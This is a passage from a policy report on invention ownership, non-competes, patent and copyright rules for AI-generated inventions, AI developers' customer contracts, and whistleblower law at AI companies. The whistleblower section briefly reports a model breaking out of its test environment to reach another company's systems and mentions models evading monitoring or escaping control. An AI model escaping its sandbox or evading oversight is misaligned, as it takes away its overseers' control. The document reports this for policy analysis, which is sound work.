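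| *Alcatel v. Brown*, IT patents | Inventors | −2% | Not measured |
| *Alcatel v. Brown*, all fields | Inventors | Not measured | −21% within a year |
| Inevitable disclosure (Contigiani and colleagues) | Inventors | −4 to −6%, citation-weighted | Fell, size not given |
| End of the professor's privilege, Germany | Researchers | −18% | Not measured |
| End of the professor's privilege, Norway | Researchers | about −50% | Not measured |

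For company inventors, limits on changing employer seem to matter about as much as ownership rules. It is not surprising that the reforms affected professors much more. Professors lost most of their income from inventions and their control over deals, whereas company engineers had usually signed both away already.

When states tightened their non-compete rules, patenting fell by about as much as it did after some rulings on who owns employees' inventions, even though the non-compete changes did not affect ownership. Part of the effect researchers attribute to ownership may therefore come from its influence on bargaining, because an employer's possible claim on an engineer's next idea can deter competitors from hiring the engineer, much as a non-compete does.

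### Faster publication and slower diffusion

Inventors changed jobs less often after the Texas ruling and after states tightened non-competes. Employers may have published their patent applications sooner after the ruling, but companies seem to have learned less from one another after the non-compete changes. These results are compatible because a patent document describes a finished invention, while an engineer who changes jobs also brings the methods and failed attempts behind it. An employer that no longer fears poaching can publish its patent applications early and still keep the know-how.

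The timing of publication also matters only for inventions that a company patents. Suppose a company patents 60 of its 100 inventions, and these become public after an average of 17 months. If it becomes confident that its staff will stay, it might patent only 50 and publish them after an average of 16 months. A researcher who looked only at patents would see faster publication, but ten fewer inventions would become public.

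The evidence for faster publication is also much thinner, since it rests on only a few hundred requests. The Texas study found that affected inventors drew on a slightly wider range of organizations, which can be consistent with the evidence of slower diffusion. It measured the mix of sources behind each patent, while Johnson and colleagues counted how many patents drew on other companies at all, and the mix can widen even as fewer patents draw on other companies.

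### Current US law

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a nationwide ban on nearly all non-competes, which it estimated covered about 30 million workers. Federal judges in Texas and Florida blocked the rule that August, a few weeks before it was due to take effect. In September 2025 the commission voted 3–1 to drop its appeals (Morgan Lewis, *FTC Rule Abandoned*, 2025). Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak had opposed the rule from the start, arguing that Congress never gave the FTC the power to make it. The FTC removed the rule from the federal code on 12 February 2026, and now pursues individual employers whose agreements it considers unfair.

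State law decides whether a non-compete is valid, and the states are moving in different directions. California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban them. Washington's governor signed a ban in March 2026 that will void existing and new agreements from 30 June 2027, according to Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026). Virginia and Tennessee have also added limits. Florida, by contrast, began in July 2025 to allow agreements of up to four years for employees who earn more than twice the average wage, according to Akin Gump's *States Continue to Restrict Non-Compete Agreements*. Many researchers and engineers earn that much, so the Florida law covers many of the people whose moves matter most for invention.

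Members of Congress have proposed new federal limits on non-competes. Congressman Scott Peters announced a bill in September that would restrict them except in certain cases (*Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity*, 2026). In October, McGreevy reported on a second bill that would ban them for workers earning under $100,000 (*GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push*, 2026). This ban would help many low-paid workers but leave out most senior engineers.

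States also decide whether to accept the inevitable disclosure doctrine. California and many others reject it, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 left the choice to them, as Written Description's *Contigiani, Barankay & Hsu on the Innovation Costs of Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2018) notes. Employers in every state can still sue a former employee who actually takes trade secrets. IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Injunctions Become Patent Noncompetes* (2026) discusses a recent California ruling on how far court orders in these cases may go. An order can protect trade secrets, but it should not stop a former technical employee from using public information, general expertise or ordinary methods of designing around a patent.

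## Who owns what an AI model discovers

Every rule described so far starts with a human inventor, who owns an idea until a law or a contract passes it to someone else. When a model produces the main idea, there may be no human inventor. An AI company can sign over to a customer only the rights it has, and it may have none.

### Inventorship in the United States

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patent cases held that an inventor must be a human being. Thaler had said he did not contribute to the ideas, so the judges did not have to decide how much a person must contribute to count as an inventor when a model helps.

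The US patent office (USPTO) first answered that question in February 2024. It asked whether the person had made a significant contribution, using the test courts use to decide which members of a team are joint inventors. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew this approach. An AI system can't be a joint inventor, so the test doesn't apply when one person works with a model. The office now treats a model as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and asks whether the person conceived the invention.

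Conception means forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The person must know every element of what the patent claims, clearly enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it without extensive research.

This sounds stricter than the old test, since contributing to an idea is easier than coming up with all of it. Rich and Borella (2025), who write about patent law, think it is more lenient. They point out that both sets of guidance rest on the same court decisions, and that the office's new director wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. The office also presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. Examiners must reject an application that lists an AI system as an inventor, but an applicant who lists a human will usually have to defend that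 claim only if a competitor later challenges the patent in court.

### Other countries, and copyright

Thaler filed similar applications around the world and lost in most places. The European Patent Office's appeal board ruled against him in 2021, but said it knew of no case law that would prevent a machine's user or owner from naming themselves as the inventor. The UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that an inventor must be a person, and that owning the machine did not entitle Thaler to a patent on its output. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court also held, in January 2025, that an inventor must be a person. China's patent office has told applicants since 2024 not to name an AI system as the inventor.

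Germany's highest civil court set the most lenient standard. In 2024 it also required a human inventor, but it accepted a person whose contribution had significantly influenced the overall result, even if an AI system did much of the work. A chemist might therefore qualify as the inventor of a molecule in Germany but not in the United States.

US copyright law similarly requires a human author. Thaler tried to register a picture with his machine named as its author, and the courts upheld the Copyright Office's refusal. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026), though it could still take up the question in another case. Copyright protects the wording of a paper or program, not the ideas in it, so the rule matters most for software. If a model writes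 a company's code without a human author, the company may have no copyright in it. Some other countries are less strict. The UK's 1988 copyright act covered computer-generated works with no human author, and in 2023 a Beijing court gave copyright in an AI-generated image to the man who had written the prompts.

### A molecule that a model proposed

Suppose a chemist at a drug company asks a model for compounds that could block a certain enzyme. The model returns 200 structures. She chooses one, and the company makes it, tests it in mice and finds that it works.

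The AI developer has no claim to a patent, because nobody there had thought of this molecule. The staff who ran the tests probably have none either. The USPTO relies on *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a case about AZT, the first HIV drug. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had decided to use AZT against the virus, and government scientists then tested it on human cells. The court held that the company's scientists had conceived most of the patented inventions before those tests, so the government scientists were not inventors of those.

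The chemist is the remaining candidate for inventor. In her favour, she has the complete structure in mind once she has read and chosen it, and she can describe it exactly. The USPTO accepts that inventors may use other people's ideas and help, and it counts a model's suggestions as help of this kind. Against her, she had only a general goal until the model returned the structure, and a person who learns of a finished invention from someone else is not its inventor. The USPTO's rule for plant patents also counts against her, because it requires a plant's inventor to have contributed to creating the plant, as well as noticing that it was unique.

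Under the 2024 guidance, recognizing the value of a model's output did not necessarily make someone an inventor. The 2025 guidance drops that statement without replacing it, so whether such a person is an inventor depends on the details.

| What the chemist did | Her claim to be the inventor |
|---|---|
| Asked for a drug and took the only structure the model returned | Weak |
| Chose one of 200 structures because she predicted how it would bind to the enzyme | Uncertain |
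| Redesigned a structure so that the body would absorb it | Fairly strong, for the redesigned molecule |
| Worked out a new way to manufacture the molecule | Strong, for the manufacturing method only |

In Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, lawyers advise making sure that at least one human conceived each element the patent claims. If a company's chemist conceived them, her pre-invention assignment gives the patent to her employer.

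If nobody conceived the molecule, no valid US patent can cover it. The company could still patent anything its staff devised later, such as the manufacturing method, but rivals could look for another method. Even without a patent, US drug law generally keeps generic copies of a new chemical drug off the market for at least five years after approval, and copies of a new biological drug, such as an antibody, for twelve. Five years is much less protection than a patent usually provides, so some drugs that are expensive to test would no longer be worth developing.

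The company may be tempted to name the chemist as the inventor anyway. The patent office would probably not object, but she would have to swear that she believed she was an inventor, and a patent with no true inventor is invalid. A generic manufacturer that wanted to sell its own version of a billion-dollar drug would ask for the records. Using a model makes a weak claim to inventorship easier to disprove, because the log may show exactly what she asked, what the model answered and when, whereas human insight rarely leaves much evidence.

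### What the developers' contracts give customers

The contracts of the three largest American developers leave ownership of output with the customer. The table covers business customers and is based on OpenAI's services agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Customer owns it, and OpenAI transfers any rights it has | Customer owns it, and Anthropic transfers any rights it has | Google "won't claim ownership" |
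| Competing use | No using output to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions | No using the service to build a competing product or service, including AI models | No using the service to develop competing models |
| Use of customers' data to improve models | Only if the customer agrees | No training on it | Not for paid services |

These terms have been fairly stable. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks contracts, recorded the same ownership clause on its *OpenAI Business Terms* page in August 2026. Its page on Google's *Gemini API Terms of Service* lists a ban on developing competing models.

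OpenAI and Anthropic both "hereby assign" their rights in a model's output to the customer, using the wording that prevailed over Stanford's in the dispute over the HIV test. But they assign only the rights they have, "if any". If nobody conceived a molecule, the developer has no patent right to transfer. The customer's ownership then means only that the developer will not claim the output for itself, and it does not stop anyone else from using the molecule.

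OpenAI and Google both warn that other customers may receive similar output. A molecule suggested by a model might also infringe an existing patent. Anthropic promises to defend customers against many intellectual property claims, but not claims that arise from practising a patented invention contained in an output. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) do cover claims that output infringes someone's rights, except where the customer has transformed the output or combined it with other products. A drug company that turns a structure into a tablet may well fall within that exception.

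### Plans to share in the value of discoveries

OpenAI has considered asking for a share of the value created with its models, as well as a fee. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that as models moved into fields such as drug discovery, licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and pricing by outcome would "share in the value created". The Information reported that she suggested at Davos that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered".

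Some users feared that OpenAI would claim part of whatever they found. Kevin Weil, who worked on science at the company, replied that Friar meant partnerships that large organizations had asked about (The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*). In February the chief executive, Sam Altman, described a possible deal in which OpenAI would cover a drug company's AI costs in return for a royalty, but said there were no such partnerships yet (Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery*, 2026). OpenAI's service terms of 13 November 2026 contain no clause claiming a share of customers' discoveries.

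A made-up example shows what such a deal would change. A molecule has a 50% chance of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds. Testing it costs the drug company 40, and using the model costs 6, which the developer either charges to the company or absorbs.

| Terms | Drug company's average gain | Developer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays 6, no royalty | 4 | 0 |
| Developer pays 6, 10% royalty | 5 | −1 |
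| Developer pays 6, 15% royalty | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Developer pays 6, 25% royalty | Project dropped | Project dropped |

The total is 4 in each of the first three rows, so the royalty only moves money between the developer and the drug company. Any rate high enough for the developer to profit (above 12%) leaves the drug company worse off than paying the fee. A drug company would agree mainly if it were short of cash or wanted to share the risk, much like the small biotechnology firms in Lerner and Merges's data that gave up rights to their funders. The deal could create value only if the stake led the developer to do something extra, such as adapting its model to the project.

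Developers have also begun to compete with their customers. Ellis-Taitt (2026) reports in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* that Anthropic bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio in April, said in August that its model Claude had designed working protein binders, and announced its own drug discovery work in October. OpenAI bought a platform for coordinating drug programmes. Anthropic also bought Mithril Medicine, a company with one employee developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy (*Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs*, PYMNTS, 2026).

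This makes Anthropic's ban on building "a competing product or service" harder to interpret. When the company sold only AI, the clause plainly meant rival AI products. Its terms don't define "competing", so a lawyer could now ask whether a customer's muscular dystrophy drug counts. Anthropic is unlikely to enforce the clause that way, since it wants drug companies as customers and partners, but a cautious customer might ask Anthropic to confirm this in writing.

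### The employee who uses a model

An employer's contract with its chemist and the developer's contract with its customer usually give ownership to the same party. If she works on the company's account, the company is the customer and owns the output. Ownership is harder to settle when she pays for her own subscription and asks about a problem at home. The developer will not claim the answer, but her employer might, under the kind of clause that lost Evan Brown his idea. In a state with a freedom-to-create law, she could keep an invention unrelated to the employer's business. She would probably lose that protection if she had logged in to the company's account, because she would have used its resources.

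Those laws, like the German and Japanese ones, were written for inventions that people make. Under Germany's Employee Inventions Act, an employee who solves a problem without the company's help earns points towards her payment, and a model supplied by the company would presumably count as help. If an invention has no human inventor, it is not an employee invention, so the company owes nobody a payment.

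This gives both sides reasons to misreport who came up with an invention. A chemist who wants the payment gains by calling the idea hers. A company that wants a patent needs her to say this, but one that plans to use the invention in secret saves money if nobody counts as the inventor. The old complaint in Germany was that managers put their names on their staff's inventions. Staff could now put their names on a model's inventions, and no colleague would have a reason to complain about losing credit.

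### What developers find with their own models

When a developer's staff run an internal model on a research problem, no customer is involved, and the developer controls both the model and the result. If the researchers conceived part of an invention, they can be inventors, and their contracts will transfer the patent to the developer. If they gave the model only a general goal, the developer is in the same position as the drug company with a molecule that nobody conceived.

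For many findings this makes no difference. US patent law excludes abstract ideas and laws of nature whoever finds them, so a mathematician who proves a theorem cannot patent it either. The public's access to such results has depended on scientists wanting to publish, for reputation or a job. An AI developer may want the publicity too, but it has no general duty to publish. If the government did not fund the work, the Bayh-Dole Act's reporting deadlines do not apply, and the company can share the result with everyone, a few partners or nobody.

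### Trade secrets without an inventor

In the United States, a model's output can be a trade secret even if it can't be patented or copyrighted. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 requires only that the information is valuable, that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that others do not know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. It doesn't require an inventor or author. A company can hold a molecule from a model as a trade secret, just as it can a customer list that nobody invented.

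However, two of the requirements are harder to meet when a model is involved. A rival that can get the same structure by asking the same model an obvious question could argue that the information was readily available. The drug company's secret is safer if its prompt contained years of unpublished laboratory data. Its test results are safer still, since a rival that obtained all 200 structures would not know which one worked.

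The company must also have protected the information while using the model. Anthropic's terms treat business customers' prompts and outputs as confidential. In its 2024 terms, Google warns users of its free service that human reviewers may read what they type, and tells them not to submit confidential information. A chemist who pasted the structure into a free service might weaken her employer's claim that it took reasonable care, though one careless prompt would not necessarily defeat that claim.

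### Reward for effort

The law reserves a share of the proceeds for the inventor, which can make a person work harder. A model does not need this incentive, because how much work it does depends on how its developer trained it and how much computing its user pays for.

Ownership still matters for the people involved, who must pick a problem worth solving, supply the data and notice which answer is promising. A chemist who gets no credit for an invention because the model produced the idea has less reason to do this carefully. But the Japanese studies suggest some caution about rewarding people with larger payments, which seem to have turned inventors there away from exploratory research.

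In Aghion and Tirole's theory, ownership should go to the side whose contribution matters more. That could be the scientist when an idea took years of their effort. If a model makes ideas easy to produce, testing becomes the larger part of the work, which strengthens the case for giving the rights to the company that runs the trials. The model's developer also has a claim because it spent heavily on the model, but customers pay it whether or not they discover anything. Its case for a stake in discoveries as well is strongest when it does extra work on one customer's problem.

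### The duty to report

An employee may keep quiet about an idea, as some lawyers thought Brown should have done. A model has no wish to start a company with its idea, and the account holder can normally read everything it produces. The problem therefore shifts from persuading people to report ideas to finding time to read them, since a valuable molecule can go unnoticed in a list of 200.

Employees who use the model can still withhold information. An employee might get the answer on a private account and say nothing, or report the invention without mentioning that the model suggested it. The employer needs to know about the model's role as much as about the invention, because a patent's validity may depend on it. A bonus for inventions would encourage employees to report the invention but leave out the model's role.

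If an invention has no human inventor, a German employer no longer has to apply for a patent when an employee reports it, and the employee cannot insist on an application. AI developers have no equivalent duty to their customers or to the public. They agree not to disclose what customers find, as customers want, so the developer cannot tell anyone about duplicated research even though it is best placed to notice it.

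### Hold-up by leaving

An employer does not need a non-compete agreement to keep an AI model, because a model cannot resign or join a rival. However, the employer's rivals use the same model at the same time.

Engineers who change jobs take knowledge with them, but a model whose developer may not train on customers' data carries nothing from one company to the next. That protects each customer's secrets, but it also removes one way knowledge used to spread. If companies replace some of their engineers with models under such contracts, fewer people will be there to leave, and those who do will have less knowledge to take with them. No law on job mobility could make up for that loss. Models plausibly also spread general expertise that once belonged to a few specialists, which would make the loss smaller.

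Staff who know how to use the model and the developer's researchers who know how to build it can still leave, so the evidence on non-competes remains relevant to them.

Hold-up can also come from the developer. A drug company might spend years building its research around one model and then face a higher price. Anthropic's terms let it end the contract or raise its rates with 30 days' notice. But it can't take back past discoveries this way, because the customer already owns the outputs and changes to the terms do not apply retroactively. A royalty agreed before the work starts is also safer for the customer than one negotiated after the molecule has succeeded, when the customer has already spent the 40 on testing. Customers can limit the remaining risk by keeping their own records and making sure they could switch to another developer's model.

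### Whether denying patents leads to secrecy

The law professor Ryan Abbott, who organized Thaler's test cases, argued in *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016) that computers should count as inventors and that their owners should hold the patents. A patent rewards the owner for disclosing and developing an invention, and without a patent the owner has more reason to keep the invention secret. Thaler made a similar argument to the appeals court, which called it speculative and said it had no basis in the text of the Patent Act. Because the judges were interpreting the statute, their ruling does not show that the prediction was wrong.

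Some economic evidence supports the idea that firms will rely more on secrecy if they can't patent what AI discovers. Companies' response to the 1998 California ruling on non-competes suggests that they switch between patents and secrecy when one becomes less useful. In Anton and Yao's model, firms keep their biggest inventions mostly secret when patents are weak, and having no patent at all should make secrecy even more attractive.

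One reply is that the rule requiring a human inventor blocks very few patents. The British government decided in 2022 to leave its patent law unchanged, partly because most people who answered its consultation thought AI could not yet invent without human help. That reason is weaker now, but applicants can usually still name someone who chose, altered or tested the output, and patent offices rarely question whether that person was the inventor. The pressure towards secrecy may therefore come less from refused applications than from doubt about whether a patent would survive in court.

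Some inventions are hard to keep secret. For example, a rival can buy a drug and analyse it, and regulators publish its structure. Secrecy is more realistic for manufacturing processes and for software that runs on the owner's servers, so a lack of patents should reduce publication most in these areas.

The value of secrecy also depends on how long the secret would last. Suppose a process saves its owner 10 a year. If there is a 10% chance each year that a rival works it out, the secret lasts ten years on average and saves 100. If rivals can ask similar models the same question, the chance might be 50%, and the secret then lasts two years and saves 20. Secrecy also carries a risk, because a rival whose own chemist conceived the same process could patent it. US law lets some earlier commercial users keep using the process, but publishing first is a surer defence because it prevents anyone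 from getting a valid patent. Wider access to strong models could therefore push companies to publish even without patents. A developer whose internal model is far ahead of anything its rivals can use has more reason to keep its discoveries secret, since its secrets should last longest.

If AI-generated inventions could be patented, a company could ask a model for thousands of plausible molecules and cheaply file claims on them. Others would then have to negotiate for rights to the few that turned out to matter. The OncoMouse case showed how much a patent holder's terms can discourage new lines of research, even though DuPont controlled only a few technologies. Patent offices could limit such claims by requiring test results, but that would favour companies with large laboratories.

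Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger. The American rule changed for every applicant on the same day in November 2025, so there is no unaffected group inside the country, and applicants have little reason to reveal how much of an invention came from a model. A researcher could compare fields where models already generate many candidates, such as drug design, with fields where they do not. But a fall in patents would be ambiguous, as in the non-compete studies, because companies might have made fewer inventions or made as many and published fewer.

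## Confidentiality and job moves at AI companies

Employees of an AI company know things about its models that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as which safety tests a model failed and how it behaved when researchers tried to control it. These facts are seldom inventions, so whether an employee may share them usually depends on confidentiality contracts and the laws that limit those contracts, rather than on the rules about who owns an invention.

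### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms that OpenAI set for departing staff. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely to be worth millions of dollars. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) reports that staff also had to decide fairly quickly.

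One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). He kept his equity because OpenAI backed down after the press coverage.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Days later, Vox published company documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. According to Business Insider, they included documents from April 2023 that set up the holding company for staff equity and gave it very broad powers over that equity. These bore Altman's signature, though that does not prove he had read the provision.

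OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released people from existing bans, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. If a researcher with $2 million in equity thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of losing it by speaking out, her expected loss is $200,000. The people who had been there longest usually had the most to lose and probably knew the most. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for approval.

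In June 2024 thirteen people signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Time reported that eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind, and six stayed anonymous. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared involved no illegal acts. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that companies could keep protecting their trade secrets.

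### What each clause forbids

A researcher's contracts can include a pre-invention assignment, a confidentiality clause and a non-disparagement clause, which bans criticism of the employer. The table shows what the employer could stop her from doing under each.

| What she does | Pre-invention assignment | Confidentiality clause | Non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founds a company on a training method she invented at work | Can stop her | Can stop her if the method is secret | No effect |
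| Tells a regulator that a model evaded its monitoring | No effect | Can stop her unless a law protects the report | May stop her |
| Calls the company reckless, using only public information | No effect | No effect | Can stop her |
| Uses her general research skills at a rival | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Giving employees more rights over their inventions would therefore do little to help someone give a warning. Suppose California let AI researchers own everything they invent. A researcher could then license her training method to a rival, but she would still break her contract if she revealed that a model had evaded its monitoring. Copyright would not stop her from revealing this, since it does not cover the facts in an internal safety report.

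Trade-secret law is a more serious obstacle. A failed safety test can be a trade secret if the company benefits commercially from keeping it secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. That exception does not cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

### California's SB 53

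California dealt with part of this problem in September 2025 by passing the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The Act covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, describes two levels of protection.

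Any employee may report violations of law, including violations of SB 53 itself. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, and forbids them to make materially false statements about such risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An employee who believes her company has misled the public about its safety plan can therefore tell the authorities, which no earlier Californian law let her do safely.

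Employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a danger when no law has been broken, if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The Act, as published on FindLaw, also bars contracts that would prevent such reports. Large developers must offer these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief the board every quarter. The Act does not protect anyone who goes to the press.

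A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and neither would a cyberattack that a person directed, however large. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person.

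A recent incident shows how hard the threshold is to apply. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. Under SB 53, the employee would have needed a reasonable belief that a single escape could cause 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or evidence that the company was breaking its own published plan. The second condition looks easier to meet, but that depends on how specific the company made the plan.

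Late amendments removed contractors from the Act's whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that these changes had weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Leaving out contractors matters because developers often hire them to attack a model and find its weaknesses. It is also unclear which employees count as responsible for safety incidents, since a court could include most people who work on security or only a small safety team.

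The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company the Act calls large. But an employee can also sue for damages, the employer bears much of the burden of proof, and California lets employees who win recover their legal fees. A lawsuit could therefore cost the company far more than the fine.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the government ways to check them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Staff are important to such checks because regulators cannot easily tell from a company's reports what the company left out.

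### Europe and the federal bills

The European Union's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. The directive covers contractors, former staff and, as LawAI notes, relatives, which matters in a region where couples often work for AI companies. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. In general, though, it only protects people who report breaches of EU law.

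On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a similar bill in Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security, a phrase that the whistleblower law for federal employees has used for decades. The table compares the three sets of rules.

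| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protects staff of outside evaluators | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Covers dangers that break no law | Only catastrophic risks, reported by safety staff | Yes, if substantial and specific | Generally no |
| Protects going public | No | No | In some circumstances |

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find gaps in it. A whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it, so the company could cite almost any response as a defence. The bill would stop an employer from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had already made a protected report, but it would not ban agreements that discourage people from reporting. It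 would provide double back pay but doesn't mention equity, which OpenAI's staff stood to lose. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or up to $5 million for a company with $500 million in revenue.

The lack of protection for evaluators will soon affect more people. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who works for an outside firm has no employment contract with the developer whose model she tests, so the bill would probably not cover her if the developer retaliated.

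Whistleblowers also have trouble proving why they lost their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under the federal bill, an employee would need to show only that a protected report had contributed to the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever a company acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise.

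Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, but Congress had passed neither version by late August. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would also protect whistleblowers, but it could override three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Employees might therefore gain a federal right but lose a state one. The three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders, citing several whistleblower accounts from that summer. They asked for binding safety standards as a minimum and listed whistleblower protections among other measures worth attention.

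### Lawsuits and paid leave

Companies also want to keep rivals from learning what their staff know. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code, when they joined OpenAI. xAI later alleged a "coordinated pattern" of misappropriation, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*.

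Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight people who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI tried again with claims about one engineer, Xuechen Li, and Lin dismissed the case for good in June. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything about xAI's chatbot Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

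The ruling fits California's refusal to accept inevitable disclosure, since a group of people changing jobs was not enough to support a claim. But it mainly protects the hiring company. xAI also sued Li himself, and an engineer who has to defend such a case alone may find that other employers avoid them until it is over, as Evan Brown did in Texas.

Britain gives employers more control because its courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable. In April 2025, the press reported that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was using them for some of its AI staff there. The non-competes reportedly lasted six months for some people and a year for some senior researchers, who were paid but did not work. The pay makes the ban much easier on the researcher, but a year is a long time to be away from such a fast-moving field. Google's staff in California can normally join a rival immediately.

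### Why companies want secrecy

AI companies have good reasons for keeping some things confidential. Hostile governments or criminals could use a stolen model without its safeguards. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a critical safety incident if it causes injury or loss of property. Publishing detailed instructions for getting round a model's safeguards could help people misuse it before the company has fixed the problem. A company that let staff speak freely about its methods might also lose trade-secret protection for those methods.

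Companies also want confidentiality for the usual commercial reason, that research is a riskier investment if rivals can copy the results. But none of these arguments justifies a lifelong ban on criticism or a contract that nobody may mention, and they do little to justify keeping a safety warning from the attorney general, who can keep it confidential.

### Paper reviews and measures of openness

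Researchers at AI companies normally need approval before they publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made this review stricter and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One employee said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security flaws, and said it delays publication to give other companies time to fix them. Such a delay can protect the public, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is holding a paper back for that reason or for commercial ones.

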